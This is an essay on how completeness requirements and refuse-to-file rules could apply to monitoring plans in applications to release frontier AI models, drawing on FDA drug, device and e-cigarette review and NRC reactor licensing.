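# Completeness Requirements and Monitoring Plans in Applications to Release AI Models

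## What a completeness requirement is and how it applies to AI models

A completeness requirement is a rule that lets a regulator turn away an incomplete application before judging whether the product deserves approval. US regulators of medicines, tobacco products, nuclear reactors and rocket launches all have some version of this rule. For AI, the rule would apply to the release of frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest current capability. Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it, through a chat service, an interface for programmers, or publication of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone can then copy and run).

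An application to release an AI model might have to include a monitoring plan describing how the developer will monitor the model in use, what will trigger action, and who will act. A regulator could refuse to consider an application without this plan only if the developer were required to apply, and most frontier models don't require an application.

Licensing of frontier AI models once looked likely. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving these models before release, lists some prominent supporters of licensing, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, who both backed it in testimony to the US Senate. Opinion has since shifted. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared state bills and international rules up to June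 2026. It found growing agreement on a lighter approach, in which developers write and publish a safety framework (a standing policy for assessing and reducing severe risks across all their models). The most demanding state proposals failed. Practical experience with completeness requirements therefore has to come from other industries. Much of it comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has explained in detail why an agency would decline to review an application.

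### From submission to release

In an approval regime, a regulator must accept or approve a release application, which is a set of documents, before the product may be released. The regulator and the applicant often meet before the application is submitted. FDA's draft guidance *Refuse to File* (2017) explains that the agency and drug companies use this meeting to agree on what a complete application will contain and which minor parts may arrive up to 30 days late.

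The regulator then conducts a completeness review, a first check of whether the application contains everything the law requires. If anything is missing, the regulator may refuse to file the application, meaning that it won't begin judging the substance. If the application is complete, the regulator accepts it and, in many regimes, this starts the review clock, the time limit for reaching a decision. In the merits review that follows, officials judge whether the product meets the legal standard, and the regulator then makes its decision. After release, the developer still has duties, such as carrying out the monitoring plan and reporting serious incidents.

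FDA reviews the same documents for completeness and for merit, and has tried hard to keep the two reviews separate. FDA's *Refuse to Accept Policy for 510(k)s* (2019, reissued 2022), which covers a common route to market for medical devices, told staff to accept or reject a file based on the objective criteria in a checklist, not the quality of the data. FDA's *SOPP 8404* (2024), an internal procedure for vaccines and other biological products, describes a refusal to file as an early signal of severe gaps rather than a final finding on the science.

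### A missing plan, an empty plan and a weak plan

Suppose a country requires approval before an AI model is released, and by law every application must include a monitoring plan. The plan must name the signals the developer will watch, the signal level at which it will act, and the person with authority to act. A hypothetical developer, Larkspur, applies to release a model that is good at finding security flaws in software.

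One version of the application has no monitoring plan. Its contents page goes straight from test results to data security. Any clerk can see that the plan is missing, and nobody could seriously contest a refusal to file.

In another version, Larkspur includes a page with the right heading but writes only that it will monitor the model in line with industry best practice and take appropriate action where necessary. The plan specifies no signal, level or person. It would pass a checklist with a single line for "monitoring plan", but would fail every line of a checklist that listed those three elements separately.

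Now suppose Larkspur has written a real plan. Larkspur will count the accounts that its filters flag for attempted break-ins, check the count every Monday, and suspend the flagged accounts once there are more than 200, with the head of security making the decision. A reviewer thinks a weekly check is far too slow for a model that could finish an attack in an afternoon. The reviewer may well be right, but whether the plan would work is a question for the merits review.

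FDA's biologics procedure draws the line in roughly the same place. Its staff may refuse to file an application that plainly omits a required section, omits critical data or analyses, or has "inadequate content". The last ground is narrower than it sounds, because FDA limits it to defects that prevent a meaningful review, such as illegible pages, untranslated passages or tables that nobody can interpret. A reviewer can assess a weak plan but not an empty one, so on a fair reading this ground wouldn't cover Larkspur's Monday plan.

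The hard drafting problem is therefore how to deal with an item that is submitted but has no real content. If lawmakers want regulators to be able to refuse an empty plan, they have to list its required elements specifically enough that an official can check whether each is there without judging its quality. FDA learned this with medical devices. Its early checklists dealt mostly with administrative elements, and by FDA's own account the agency accepted many inadequate submissions and then spent a great deal of time writing long letters to request the missing information.

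### Four legal positions

The law can put a developer who wants to release a model in one of four positions.

- Approval needed: the developer may not release until a regulator agrees.
- Notification needed: the developer must send documents to a regulator, but needs no approval before release.
- Publication needed: the developer must make documents public, and no official has to receive or accept them first.
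- Nothing needed: the developer may share documents or give testers access if it likes.

The name of a filing is a poor guide to which position applies. American law calls the 510(k) device file a "premarket notification", but the process counts as approval in the sense used here, because the company cannot sell the device until FDA finds it substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

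A refusal to file can block a release only if the release depends on the regulator accepting the filing. If Larkspur were in a country that required only notification and it filed without a monitoring plan, the regulator would tell it that the notice was incomplete, but Larkspur could still release the model the same afternoon. The regulator might fine it for breaching the duty to notify, and the prospect of a fine will persuade some companies to comply. A legislature can make the refusal block release by requiring companies to wait, say, 30 days after submitting a complete notice before they release a model. The regime would then be close to an approval regime, even if the law does not call it one.

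If the law requires developers only to publish information, the regulator has no application to refuse as incomplete. An enforcement agency can compare what the developer published with what the law demands, but usually only after the model has been released. If the law requires nothing, the agency has no legal standard for that comparison. Government testing of models in the United States, for example, is currently voluntary, and Mike Sexton of the think tank Third Way objects in *Check Before Launch* (2026) that developers can withdraw at any time.

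### Why the clock matters

Even where approval is needed, how much a completeness review can do depends on what starts the review period and what happens if that period ends without a decision. Some laws provide for default clearance, which allows the product to be released if the regulator misses its deadline.

Suppose Larkspur's regulator has 90 days to decide on an application, after which the model is cleared by default. The application arrives on day 0 without a monitoring plan, the regulator asks for one on day 20, and Larkspur sends it on day 80. If the clock started on receipt and nothing stops it, officials have ten days to judge the plan before the model is cleared. If the clock starts only when the application is complete, they have until day 170. Sending the plan late helps Larkspur under the first rule and hurts it under the second, even though the plan and the standard it must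 meet are the same.

If the review clock starts only once an application is complete, there is the opposite danger that a regulator never starts it, so the completeness review has its own deadline. For new drugs, *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), gives FDA 60 days to decide whether to file an application. For 510(k) devices, FDA allows itself 15 days to check completeness. If it misses that deadline, the submission moves on to review on the merits, where FDA can still ask for whatever is missing. This is much milder than clearing the device by default, because the device stays off the market during the review.

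The United States used to clear medicines by default, and this shaped the best-known refusal in the history of drug regulation. When Frances Kelsey joined FDA as a medical reviewer in August 1960, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after the agency received its application unless the agency objected. In an account FDA has published, Kelsey described the prod that came on the fifty-ninth day and the constant fear that someone would fail to act in time, which she understood had happened once. FDA could stop the 60-day clock by telling the company that its application was incomplete.

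Kelsey and her colleagues did that with thalidomide, a sleeping pill already on sale in Europe. Their letter neither approved nor rejected the drug, and it restarted the 60-day clock, as Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* recounts. Merrell, the company that wanted to sell the drug, sent more material, the reviewers found more deficiencies, and the cycle repeated. Meanwhile, Kelsey came across a letter in a medical journal reporting nerve damage in patients. Researchers in Germany and Australia later linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Merrell never won approval to sell it in the United States, and the near miss helped the drug amendments of 1962 pass, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. Since those amendments, a new drug has needed an affirmative decision.

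The approval deadline also shaped this episode, which is usually told as the story of one stubborn reviewer. Kelsey's main complaint was that many of the clinical reports were closer to testimonials than to scientific studies. That is an objection to quality, and under a modern regime much of it would belong in the merits review. But approval fell due automatically every 60 days, and reviewers kept the drug off the market by finding the application "incomplete", so they had every reason to use the word broadly. Kelsey herself thought it unsporting to put an application aside and sneak in an "incomplete" at the last minute. A legislature that adopts default clearance for AI models should expect the same pressure on its reviewers. Without default clearance, a finding of incompleteness does little more than delay the applicant.

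### Arguments for and against the requirement

The argument for completeness requirements that is best supported by experience is that they save reviewers' time. Officials who review half an application will have to go through it again when the other half arrives. FDA adds that the applicant benefits too, because it learns of a serious gap within 60 days rather than at the end of a full review. Saving reviewers' time would probably matter even more to an AI regulator than it does to FDA. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, has a budget of $15 million. Sexton considers that too little to assess models systematically even now, when nobody has to apply to release one.

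Equal treatment is another reason for a fixed list, which holds every developer to the same requirements. FDA's drug reviewers use standard checklists partly for consistency, according to *Good Review Practice*, the agency's manual for its staff. Sexton describes a June 2026 case that shows what can happen without a list. The US government used an export control directive to cut off access to Anthropic's model Fable 5 after another company reported a way around its safeguards, and Sexton doubts that officials would have done the same to a comparable OpenAI model. A completeness rule would not prevent favouritism, but it would make unequal demands easier to spot.

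The requirement also makes developers plan early. Under the same FDA manual, applicants cannot build an application piece by piece through later amendments. For a monitoring plan, this may be the strongest reason to require completeness, since a company that must name its trigger levels before release has to choose them before it has customers to lose. Kelsey noticed that withdrawing an approval was tedious, so it was better for regulators to resolve problems first. Withdrawal is close to impossible once a model's weights have been published.

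One objection to a completeness requirement is that it delays release. Developers release frontier models every few months, and a 60-day completeness check like FDA's for drugs would take up much of that interval before anyone had judged the application's merits. Repeated refusals would add to the delay. FDA has at least once revised its device policy to let staff resolve gaps with companies without stopping and restarting the review clock each time, according to Citeline's trade press report *More Leeway For Reviewers In Updated 510(k) 'Refuse-To-Accept' Policy*. A short deadline for the check answers much of the objection, but not all of it, because a regulator in a hurry will check little more than headings.

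That leads to box-ticking, in which developers learn to write plans that satisfy the list but may still be bad. More specific lists help prevent empty plans, but each added detail, such as a number or a response time, fixes in advance something that reviewers might have judged better case by case. In AI, such details also go out of date quickly.

The most troubling objection to completeness requirements is that an agency can use them to present a discretionary judgment as a procedural one. On February 3, 2026, FDA refused to file Moderna's application for an mRNA flu vaccine. The application included a trial with 40,000 participants. BioSpace's *All the Ways Moderna’s Flu Vaccine Rejection Letter Shocked Us* quotes the agency's finding that the file was "not sufficiently complete" for review because Moderna had compared its vaccine with a standard flu shot and not with the best available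 care. The complaint had some basis, since Moderna acknowledged that FDA had recommended a different comparison for people over 65. But the agency's own procedure for biologics leaves "nuances of study design" to the full review. Associated Press' *FDA backtracks and agrees to review Moderna mRNA flu vaccine* (2026) reports that FDA reversed itself about a week after the refusal became public. Such refusals are unusual. BioSpace cites a study that counted 98 refusals to file among about 2,400 applications between 2008 and 2017.

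The drug rules contain a partial remedy. A company that disagrees with a refusal to file can ask for an informal conference within 30 days and then insist that FDA file the application "over protest" and review it as it stands. This is risky for the company, because under the eCFR an uncorrected deficiency is a ground for refusing approval, but the agency then has to make its case on the merits. A release law for AI models could easily copy this, and it probably should, because it is hard to distinguish an empty plan from one that a regulator simply dislikes.

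Most of the regimes that deal with AI never reach this problem, because they do not require approval. As each law or proposal is written, the positions are these:

| Case | Legal position before release |
|---|---|
| New medicines | Approval |
| Medical devices on the 510(k) route | Approval, under the name of notification |
| E-cigarettes | Approval |
| Nuclear reactors | Approval |
| Rocket launches | Approval |
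| Public generative AI services in China | Approval in practice, under the name of registration |
| High-risk AI systems in the European Union | Notification by registration for most; an outside certificate for some |
| Frontier models in the European Union | Notification |
| Frontier models in California, New York and Illinois | Publication |
| White House review of frontier models, 2026 | Nothing (voluntary) |
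| Bills in Congress | Nothing yet; the position would differ from bill to bill |

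## Medicines, medical devices and e-cigarettes: refusing to file an incomplete application

FDA refuses incomplete applications for medicines, medical devices and e-cigarettes, with very different results. Federal regulations have listed the required contents of a drug application for decades, and FDA refuses to file about ten drug applications a year. E-cigarette makers had to apply for millions of products by September 2020, before FDA had finished its rule on what an application must contain. Six years later, the courts are still deciding what FDA could fairly require of them.

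### The 60-day decision on a new drug

In its 60-day check of a new drug application, FDA decides whether the application is "sufficiently complete to permit a substantive review" (eCFR). If nothing important is missing, FDA files the application and tells the company in writing. The filing date is normally day 60, even if the reviewers finish their check earlier.

FDA then has 180 days, called the filing clock, to approve the drug or offer a hearing to a company that has asked for one. It also has an earlier deadline, 180 days after receiving the application, to send either an approval or a "complete response letter" explaining what prevents approval. Missing either deadline does not allow the company to sell the drug.

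FDA may refuse to file an application on any of nine grounds, most of which a clerk could check. For example, the company may have left out the application form, used the wrong format, or failed to translate a section into English. It may also have sent neither a complete environmental assessment nor enough information to show that it is exempt from one. Two of the grounds cover applications for a drug that duplicates one FDA has already approved.

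The company must also state that its laboratory studies followed FDA's rules, and that its clinical trials followed the rules on ethics review and informed consent. A company that broke those rules can still get its application filed if it briefly explains why. At this stage FDA only checks that the statement is there, and reviewers can decide later how much the lapse matters. The same approach would suit a monitoring plan for an AI model. The law could require a developer to name the level of misuse at which it will act, or explain why it can't.

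The remaining ground is much broader and lets FDA refuse to file an application that does not "on its face" contain the information that the drug statute and the regulation on contents require. FDA guidance applies the phrase to gaps that prevent a complete review, so an obvious but trivial omission need not lead to refusal.

Refusal on any of the nine grounds is optional, and FDA can file a flawed application if it thinks reviewers can work with it. FDA must refuse when a company has taken the wrong legal route, for instance by seeking drug approval for a product that needs a biologics licence. Only companies refused on one of the nine optional grounds have the right to an informal conference and to filing over protest. A company that took the wrong route has to amend its application and resubmit it.

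Filing over protest also delays the review. Suppose FDA receives an application on day 0 and refuses to file it on day 60, and the company asks for a conference on day 75. If the company still wants a full review after the conference, FDA files the application with a date of day 135, which is 60 days after the request. The filing clock then runs to day 315 instead of day 240, as it would have without the refusal. That is 75 days later, although the company does not have to resubmit the application.

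FDA can address small gaps in an application without refusing to file it. Reviewers must make "every reasonable effort" to tell companies promptly about easily corrected deficiencies, so that companies can submit amendments during the review. For new chemical entities and major new uses of existing drugs, FDA also offers a meeting at about day 90 to discuss the problems found so far. An AI regulator with similar options could reserve refusals for applications that its staff cannot review.

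The procedure is harsher for generic drugs. FDA weighs how many deficiencies an application has and how serious they are. A company whose application is refused cannot have it filed over protest. It can withdraw the application, correct and resubmit it, or do nothing, in which case FDA may treat it as withdrawn after a year.

Medical devices on the 510(k) route get the fastest check of the three, the 15-day checklist review described in the previous section. For drugs, officials have 60 days and apply a vaguer test. That probably suits medicines, since a cancer drug and an antibiotic need different evidence and no single checklist would fit both. A monitoring plan for an AI model looks more like the device case. Its elements are much the same from one model to the next, so a short checklist would be enough.

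### Why FDA refused 98 drug applications

*Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) is the source of the count of 98 refusals that came up during the dispute over Moderna's flu vaccine. All four authors worked at FDA and could read letters that the agency generally may not publish while a drug remains unapproved. Earlier analyses relied on the few letters that had become public.

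The study covered 2,475 applications that FDA's drug centre received from 2008 to 2017. Of these, 1,180 were new drug applications and 1,295 were efficacy supplements, which ask FDA to approve an existing drug for a new use or a new group of patients. FDA refused to file 6.2% of the new drug applications and 1.9% of the supplements, or 4% overall. It refused five applications twice, so it sent 103 refusal letters in total.

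The letters contained 644 reasons in total, with a median of four per letter. Two authors independently sorted the reasons by subject and agreed 91% of the time.

| Subject of the deficiency | Reasons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, manufacturing and controls | 125 | 19% |
| Clinical safety | 102 | 16% |
| Organization of the application and legal requirements | 100 | 16% |
| Clinical efficacy | 94 | 15% |
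| Other scientific and technical subjects | 223 | 35% |

Scientific subjects account for 84.5% of the reasons, but this figure does not separate missing material from material that FDA found too weak. Chahal and colleagues describe the deficiencies mainly as missing information that reviewers needed to evaluate a drug's quality, safety and efficacy. On that description, an application with no safety analysis has a scientific deficiency, even though anyone could see the gap. The figure therefore does not show how often FDA judged the science while claiming only to check for completeness. The distinction between missing and weak material mattered in Moderna's case, and outsiders can't easily check it because most of the letters are still secret.

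In 27 of the 103 refusal letters, FDA pointed to advice it had given before submission that the company had not followed, so these refusals should not have been a surprise. The advice concerned the design of clinical trials in nine of those letters and chemistry or manufacturing in seven. Meetings before submission help only if companies act on the advice, and some appear to prefer risking a refusal.

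Refusals also did more than delay applications. Companies resubmitted 53 of the 98 applications, after a median of 182 days, and FDA had approved 38 of those by July 2019. The approved applications took a median of 784 days from first submission to approval, including any later rounds of review. Another 37 had still not been resubmitted a median of six years after the first refusal. Some of those drugs may have had no chance of approval anyway, so the refusal was not necessarily what stopped them. An AI developer that needed six months to repair an application would often have a newer model ready by then, and might drop the old application and start again.

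Companies insisted on filing over protest only four times in the ten years, and FDA approved none of those drugs after full review. Chahal and colleagues conclude that protesting may not be worthwhile. Four cases are too few to prove much, and the same officials who refused an application may be hard to win over later, but the result is consistent with FDA having been right about the gaps.

Companies disclosed only 16 of the 103 letters, usually within days, and only 35 of the 644 reasons. None released a full letter. FDA later posted redacted letters for 29 of the 38 drugs it had approved, typically almost three years after the refusal. An internal report had recommended in 2010 that FDA disclose refusals and their contents as they happen, but the agency had not done so by the time of the study. An AI regulator would do better to publish at least the list of missing items. Other developers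 could learn from the list, and the public could see whether officials were refusing empty plans or just plans they disliked.

### Plans for the period after approval

Drug applications contain something close to a monitoring plan, though the requirement is weak. According to the eCFR, an application must include a concluding discussion of the drug's benefits and risks, which covers any additional studies or surveillance the company plans to carry out once the drug is on sale. FDA could therefore, in principle, refuse to file an application that left out this discussion.

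Because of the word "any", a company that plans no surveillance can leave out this discussion and still file a complete application. FDA can use the completeness review to make a company disclose its surveillance plans, but this provision does not let FDA use the review to make a company plan surveillance. Copying the wording into an AI law would have the same result. If lawmakers want every developer to monitor its model, the law has to require both the monitoring and a description of it in the application.

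Medical devices that use machine learning are a closer parallel to AI models, because the product may change after the regulator has cleared it. FDA addresses this with predetermined change control plans, in which a company specifies certain modifications in advance. DiAngelo (2024), writing for the regulatory news service AgencyIQ, reported that FDA had first drafted guidance on these plans for machine-learning devices and then proposed extending them to all medical devices. FDA allows companies to submit such a plan, so leaving it out does not make an application incomplete. The company presumably just has to go back to FDA when it wants to make the change.

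The plan therefore rewards companies for thinking ahead, which may work better than threatening them. AI developers change their products often, and one that could get a year's updates cleared at once would have a strong reason to describe them carefully. But a change control plan covers only the changes a company intends to make, so a developer would still need a monitoring plan to deal with how people use the product.

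### Millions of e-cigarette applications

E-cigarettes were already on sale when the approval requirement began to apply to them. A 2009 statute bars companies from selling a new tobacco product unless FDA finds it "appropriate for the protection of the public health", and "new" means not on the market before 15 February 2007. In 2016, FDA decided that e-cigarettes counted as tobacco products. Almost all of them were new, so selling them without FDA authorization became illegal. The agency held off enforcement to give companies time to apply, and a federal court eventually set a deadline of 9 September 2020. The Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) describes this history in detail.

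By the deadline, more than 500 companies had applied for over 6.5 million products. The number is high for an industry of that size because every small variant of a product needed its own application, as Filter's *Why the FDA Denied 4.5 Million Product Applications From One Vape Company* explains. A company selling many flavours could file thousands of applications for one product.

One company, JD Nova Group, accounted for more than two-thirds of the total. On 9 August 2021 it received a refusal to file covering about 4.5 million products. FDA (2021) explained that the applications lacked an adequate environmental assessment, which FDA's regulations under a general environmental statute require for every product the agency authorizes. JD Nova could submit complete applications at any time, but it had to take the products off the market at once or risk enforcement action, and shops could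 no longer sell them.

The refusal shows how much work a completeness requirement can save. FDA disposed of millions of applications without having to decide whether any of the products helped smokers quit or addicted teenagers. The refusal also shows what critics dislike about such requirements. Filter blamed the outcome on technicalities that burden small companies most, and the environmental effects of flavoured liquid were not what worried the public about vaping.

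This may not have been purely a check for completeness, because FDA did more than find that the assessments were missing. It said that an assessment adequate for filing "addresses the relevant environmental issues", which leaves an official some room for judgment. The drug regulation leaves less room, because it requires an assessment to address each item in a set format. An AI regulator would be safer following the drug regulation's approach, since a developer can check its own plan against a list of items before it applies.

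By September 2021, FDA had finished the filing check for about 90% of the applications submitted through this route by the deadline. It had refused many of them for plainer gaps, such as missing ingredient lists or product labels. Companies kept applying, and FDA (2023) reported that by March 2023 they had sought authorization for nearly 26 million products. FDA had decided on more than 99% of these and had authorized 23 e-cigarette products and devices.

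An AI licensing law would face a similar problem as soon as it took effect, because people already use many frontier models. If the law covered those models, developers would have to apply for products with millions of users, and a refusal to file would mean withdrawing a service instead of delaying one. Lawmakers would also have to define what counts as a separate model. If each update, size and specialized version needed its own application, the regulator could be overwhelmed by near-identical applications, as FDA was.

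FDA has also missed its statutory deadline, which is 180 days from receipt of an application. It issued its first decisions on these applications almost a year after the September 2020 filing deadline. An e-cigarette still can't be sold legally when FDA is late, so the delay hurts the applicant. Subsidiaries of the tobacco companies Altria and R.J. Reynolds are now challenging the authorization rule in court. According to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*, they complain that reviews run years late while illegal Chinese products flood the market. Slow review leaves a company that follows the rules worse off than one that ignores them, and an AI regulator without enough staff could create the same incentive to ignore the rules.

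### Did FDA change its demands midway?

Applications that passed the filing check went on to merits review, where FDA denied them in large numbers. Its first wave of denials covered about 1.2 million products from 320 companies. Two of those companies, Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, make flavoured e-cigarette liquids. They argued that FDA changed its requirements after they had applied.

The companies had some grounds for feeling misled. At a public meeting in 2018, FDA said it would not insist on any specific studies. In its 2019 guidance, FDA accepted that long-term data might not exist for such new products, and let companies rely on alternatives such as reviews of published literature. Triton and Vapetasia applied on the last possible day, with a literature review that they and similar companies had paid for together. Vapetasia also submitted a survey of adult users.

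In July 2021, after receiving millions of applications, FDA wrote an internal memo that called the lack of certain studies a "fatal flaw". An applicant needed either a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to different products by chance, or a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. A second memo in August allowed other study designs if they reliably compared flavoured products with tobacco-flavoured ones. FDA withdrew that memo eight days later, just before it denied the two companies' applications. In its orders, FDA said that the companies had no trial, cohort study or other robust evidence that their flavours did more for adult smokers than tobacco-flavoured products did.

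FDA adopted its final rule on the contents of applications on 5 October 2021, more than a year after the filing deadline and some weeks after the first denials.

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ruled for the companies. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in April 2025. Justice Alito wrote for the Court that an agency may change its policy if it shows that it knows it is doing so, gives good reasons, and takes account of anyone who has seriously relied on the old policy. On the main points, the Court found that FDA had not really changed its policy. FDA had never committed itself to a minimum standard of evidence. In its guidance, it had recommended comparisons with other products and warned that fruit and candy flavours attracted young people. It had also said it would concentrate enforcement on cartridge devices, but it had never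 promised to exempt other kinds.

Justice Alito described FDA as "feeling its way toward a final stance" and said that it could not or would not tell applicants clearly what to provide. Justice Sotomayor joined the ruling but rejected that description. In her view, FDA had reasonably left companies some flexibility about the form of their evidence, and the statute itself made clear that the evidence would have to be rigorous.

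The Court noted that Triton and Vapetasia could not have built up decades of reliance on FDA's policy, because they were in the first wave of decisions. The first developers to apply to release an AI model would be in the same position. The Court also assumed, without deciding, that an agency has to justify departing from non-binding guidance. A developer that wants to know what its monitoring plan must contain would therefore be unwise to rely on guidance alone.

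### The plans that FDA did not read

The part of the case closest to AI monitoring concerns marketing plans, in which companies described how they would restrict sales to keep young people from taking up their products. FDA suggested age-verification technology, quantity limits, mystery shoppers and retailer screening, and in its 2019 proposed rule it called the plans "critical" to its review. Triton and Vapetasia submitted plans with age checks, quantity limits and requirements for retailers.

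FDA then decided, "for the sake of efficiency", not to evaluate the marketing plans. It said strong enough restrictions might in theory offset the appeal of flavours to young people, but no plan it had seen came close. The Fifth Circuit held that ignoring the plans was unlawful. In the Supreme Court, FDA did not contest that point but argued that the mistake made no difference, because it had later read very similar plans from other companies and denied those applications too. The justices thought the Fifth Circuit had been too strict about when such a mistake matters, but suspected that FDA's test was too loose. They sent the question back to the lower court.

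FDA's reasoning had some merit. If a product is dangerous enough, promises about how the company will sell it may never be sufficient, and reading hundreds of thousands of them would waste reviewers' time. FDA had even warned in 2020 that age verification alone would not solve the problem. But it had also told companies that the plans were critical, and they had spent money writing them. An AI regulator could easily repeat the mistake by making monitoring plans compulsory and then deciding that, for models with certain capabilities, no amount of monitoring would be enough. It should announce that conclusion before developers apply. Otherwise developers will spend money on plans that protect nobody, and the regulator may still lose in court for failing to read them.

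### Publishing requirements in advance

The Supreme Court expressly left open whether FDA should have adopted its standard of evidence as a formal rule. To adopt such a rule, an agency publishes a proposal, invites public comments and responds to them before the rule takes effect. The process is slow, but companies learn what evidence they will need while they still have time to gather it.

The Fifth Circuit has since answered the question in the companies' favour. Its August 2026 decision in seven consolidated cases concerned FDA's "comparative-efficacy standard", which required evidence that flavoured products do more good than tobacco-flavoured ones (Fifth Circuit, 2026). The judges held that FDA had applied the standard so consistently that it amounted to a rule, and that the agency had never put it out for comment. According to the law firm Spencer Fane's summary, *Fifth Circuit Determines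 FDA’s E-Cigarette Review Standard Violated Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (2026), the court threw out the denials and told FDA to rethink the standard or adopt it properly.

The ruling still lets FDA weigh comparative evidence and does not require it to authorize any product, as Keller and Heckman, the law firm that represented companies in the case, acknowledges. The firm's *Fifth Circuit Vacates FDA PMTA Denials* explains that the dispute was about whether FDA could treat the comparison as a binding requirement without first giving the industry notice and a chance to comment. The FDA Law Blog describes a decision in which the same court had sided with FDA on a related point, calling the standard "a balancing test, not a ban" and holding that the tobacco statute's own provisions on rulemaking did not apply. In June 2026, the court also upheld FDA's denial of menthol products from Triton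 and Vapetasia because FDA had reasonably found that the benefits for adult smokers did not outweigh the risk to the young, according to Tobacco Reporter's *5th Circ. Backs FDA's Block on Vape Marketing* (2026).

FDA's rule on the contents of applications has fared better in court than the unpublished standard. A group of manufacturers challenged the rule, arguing that FDA had not properly considered the cost to small businesses, and the Fifth Circuit upheld it in February 2026. Tobacco Reporter's *Fifth Circuit Affirms FDA’s Vape Rule* (2026) notes that one of the court's reasons was that Congress itself had imposed key requirements, such as submitting all known information on health risks, and FDA could not waive them. The challenge that succeeded in August made a different legal argument, so the two results are not directly comparable. Still, a requirement set by statute and detailed in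 a published rule is harder to challenge than one that officials developed in internal memos.

There is a reasonable case against setting every requirement in advance. FDA was regulating a product that had barely existed ten years earlier, and it learned as it went. After it cracked down on flavoured cartridges, young people moved to flavoured disposables, which a rule limited to cartridges would have missed. The Supreme Court accepted that agencies may generally develop their standards case by case unless a statute forbids it. AI changes faster than e-cigarettes do, and a regulator that had to finish a formal rule before responding to each new danger would always be behind.

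That argument is much stronger for the merits review than for the completeness review. Officials can't list in advance every judgment they will make about a plan's quality, but they can list what an application must include. A regulator that plans to refuse applications without a monitoring plan can publish the plan's required elements first and set the application deadline some months later. FDA did this in the opposite order, partly because a court had set its deadline. Nearly five years after its first denials, it was still defending them.

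## Nuclear reactors and rocket launches: accepting an application before judging it

The FDA could have listed in advance what an e-cigarette application had to contain. This is harder for a new kind of reactor or rocket, because the regulator may not know which questions matter until it has studied the design. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors in the United States, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, both have to decide whether to accept an application before they fully understand it. The NRC normally requires much more at that point than the FAA does.

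### What docketing decides

A reactor application begins as a "tendered" application. The NRC has it and the public can read it, but it has no docket number and the detailed review has not begun. Under the eCFR's *Filing of application*, staff generally take 30 days to decide whether the application is complete and acceptable for docketing. If it isn't, they must tell the applicant where it falls short. In selected cases the NRC may also assess technical adequacy at this stage, and the decision then generally takes 60 days. The NRC's rules therefore explicitly allow it to combine completeness and technical checks, which caused trouble for the FDA over Moderna's flu vaccine.

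The NRC once accepted applications that had enough information for staff to begin a review. Its *Acceptance Review Process* (2014) raised the standard to enough information to "conduct" the review. Staff can begin reviewing the first chapters of an application while the last ones are missing, but they can't plan the whole review without them.

Docketing an application does not indicate whether the NRC will grant the licence, as the agency explains in *Oklo Power LLC* (2020), a notice that it had docketed an application from the company Oklo. Staff can also keep asking for information after docketing.

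### Oklo's Aurora reactor

Oklo applied on 11 March 2020 to build and operate one small reactor, the Aurora, at Idaho National Laboratory. The Aurora would produce about 1.5 megawatts of electricity and use heat pipes to carry heat away from the core, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*. Oklo wanted a combined licence, which covers construction and operation, so its application had to contain the complete design and all the necessary site information.

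The NRC docketed the application on 5 June 2020 even though its staff had found many gaps. According to the NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022), the letter that later ended the review, staff would normally have sent Oklo a list of the gaps. If Oklo could fill them within about six months, the application would have stayed in its tendered state. If not, Oklo could have withdrawn it.

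Instead, the staff invented a review in two steps. They gave themselves five months to settle four basic matters with Oklo:

- the worst accident that could credibly happen at the plant
- which equipment counted as safety-related
- how far the quality assurance programme extended
- which regulations applied to a design like this one

Only then would they set a schedule for the full review, which they still hoped to finish within the NRC's standard 36 months.

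The first two matters were never settled. Oklo had its own methods for choosing the worst credible accident and for classifying equipment. It also claimed that the Aurora needed no safety-related equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. If that was right, much of an ordinary reactor review would be unnecessary, so the staff wanted to see how Oklo had reached that conclusion before reviewing anything else.

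The NRC staff held public meetings in August 2020 and sent Oklo written questions in September. Oklo replied on 30 October. On 17 November, the NRC told Oklo that the replies had improved its understanding but that it still could not define the full review. Oklo asked for a pause in December and submitted two general reports on its methods in July 2021. The staff checked each report for completeness and listed eight areas in which information was missing. After three more meetings, Oklo sent revised reports, but the staff found nothing substantively new in them. On 6 January 2022, nearly 22 months after receiving the application, the NRC rejected both reports as incomplete and denied the application itself.

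The NRC relied on a rule that lets it deny an application when the applicant fails to answer a request for information in time. Oklo had answered, but the NRC in effect treated its answers as missing because the material was "conceptual in nature" and did not describe methods that anyone else could repeat. For example, the staff asked under what conditions the accident method would apply. Oklo proposed requiring users to have an approved quality assurance programme, and the staff replied that this was not specific enough to work with. Larkspur's promise to monitor its model "in line with industry best practice" has the same defect.

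The denial was "without prejudice", meaning that Oklo could apply again. The NRC made no finding on whether the design was safe. Oklo could also demand a hearing. But the NRC warned that it would check any new application for completeness on arrival and would not docket an incomplete one.

### Why the NRC accepted an application with known gaps

The NRC let the Aurora application through the first check despite seeing gaps in it. World Nuclear News' *NRC to begin first-of-a-kind licence review* reports that the agency had little precedent for setting consistent acceptance standards for so new a design. The NRC also considered it in the national interest to allow innovation in advanced reactors, as a 2019 law had urged.

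Both reasons are respectable, but the leniency probably did not help Oklo. The public notice of June 2020 described the application as acceptable and said a detailed technical review would follow, without mentioning any gaps. For the next 19 months the review was in effect still a completeness check, although Oklo's own pause accounted for a good part of that time. Energy Central called the cost to Oklo substantial and reported that the NRC had expected to spend 1,800 hours on its review of safety and design. Under the usual procedure, Oklo would have received a list of gaps and had about six months to fill them.

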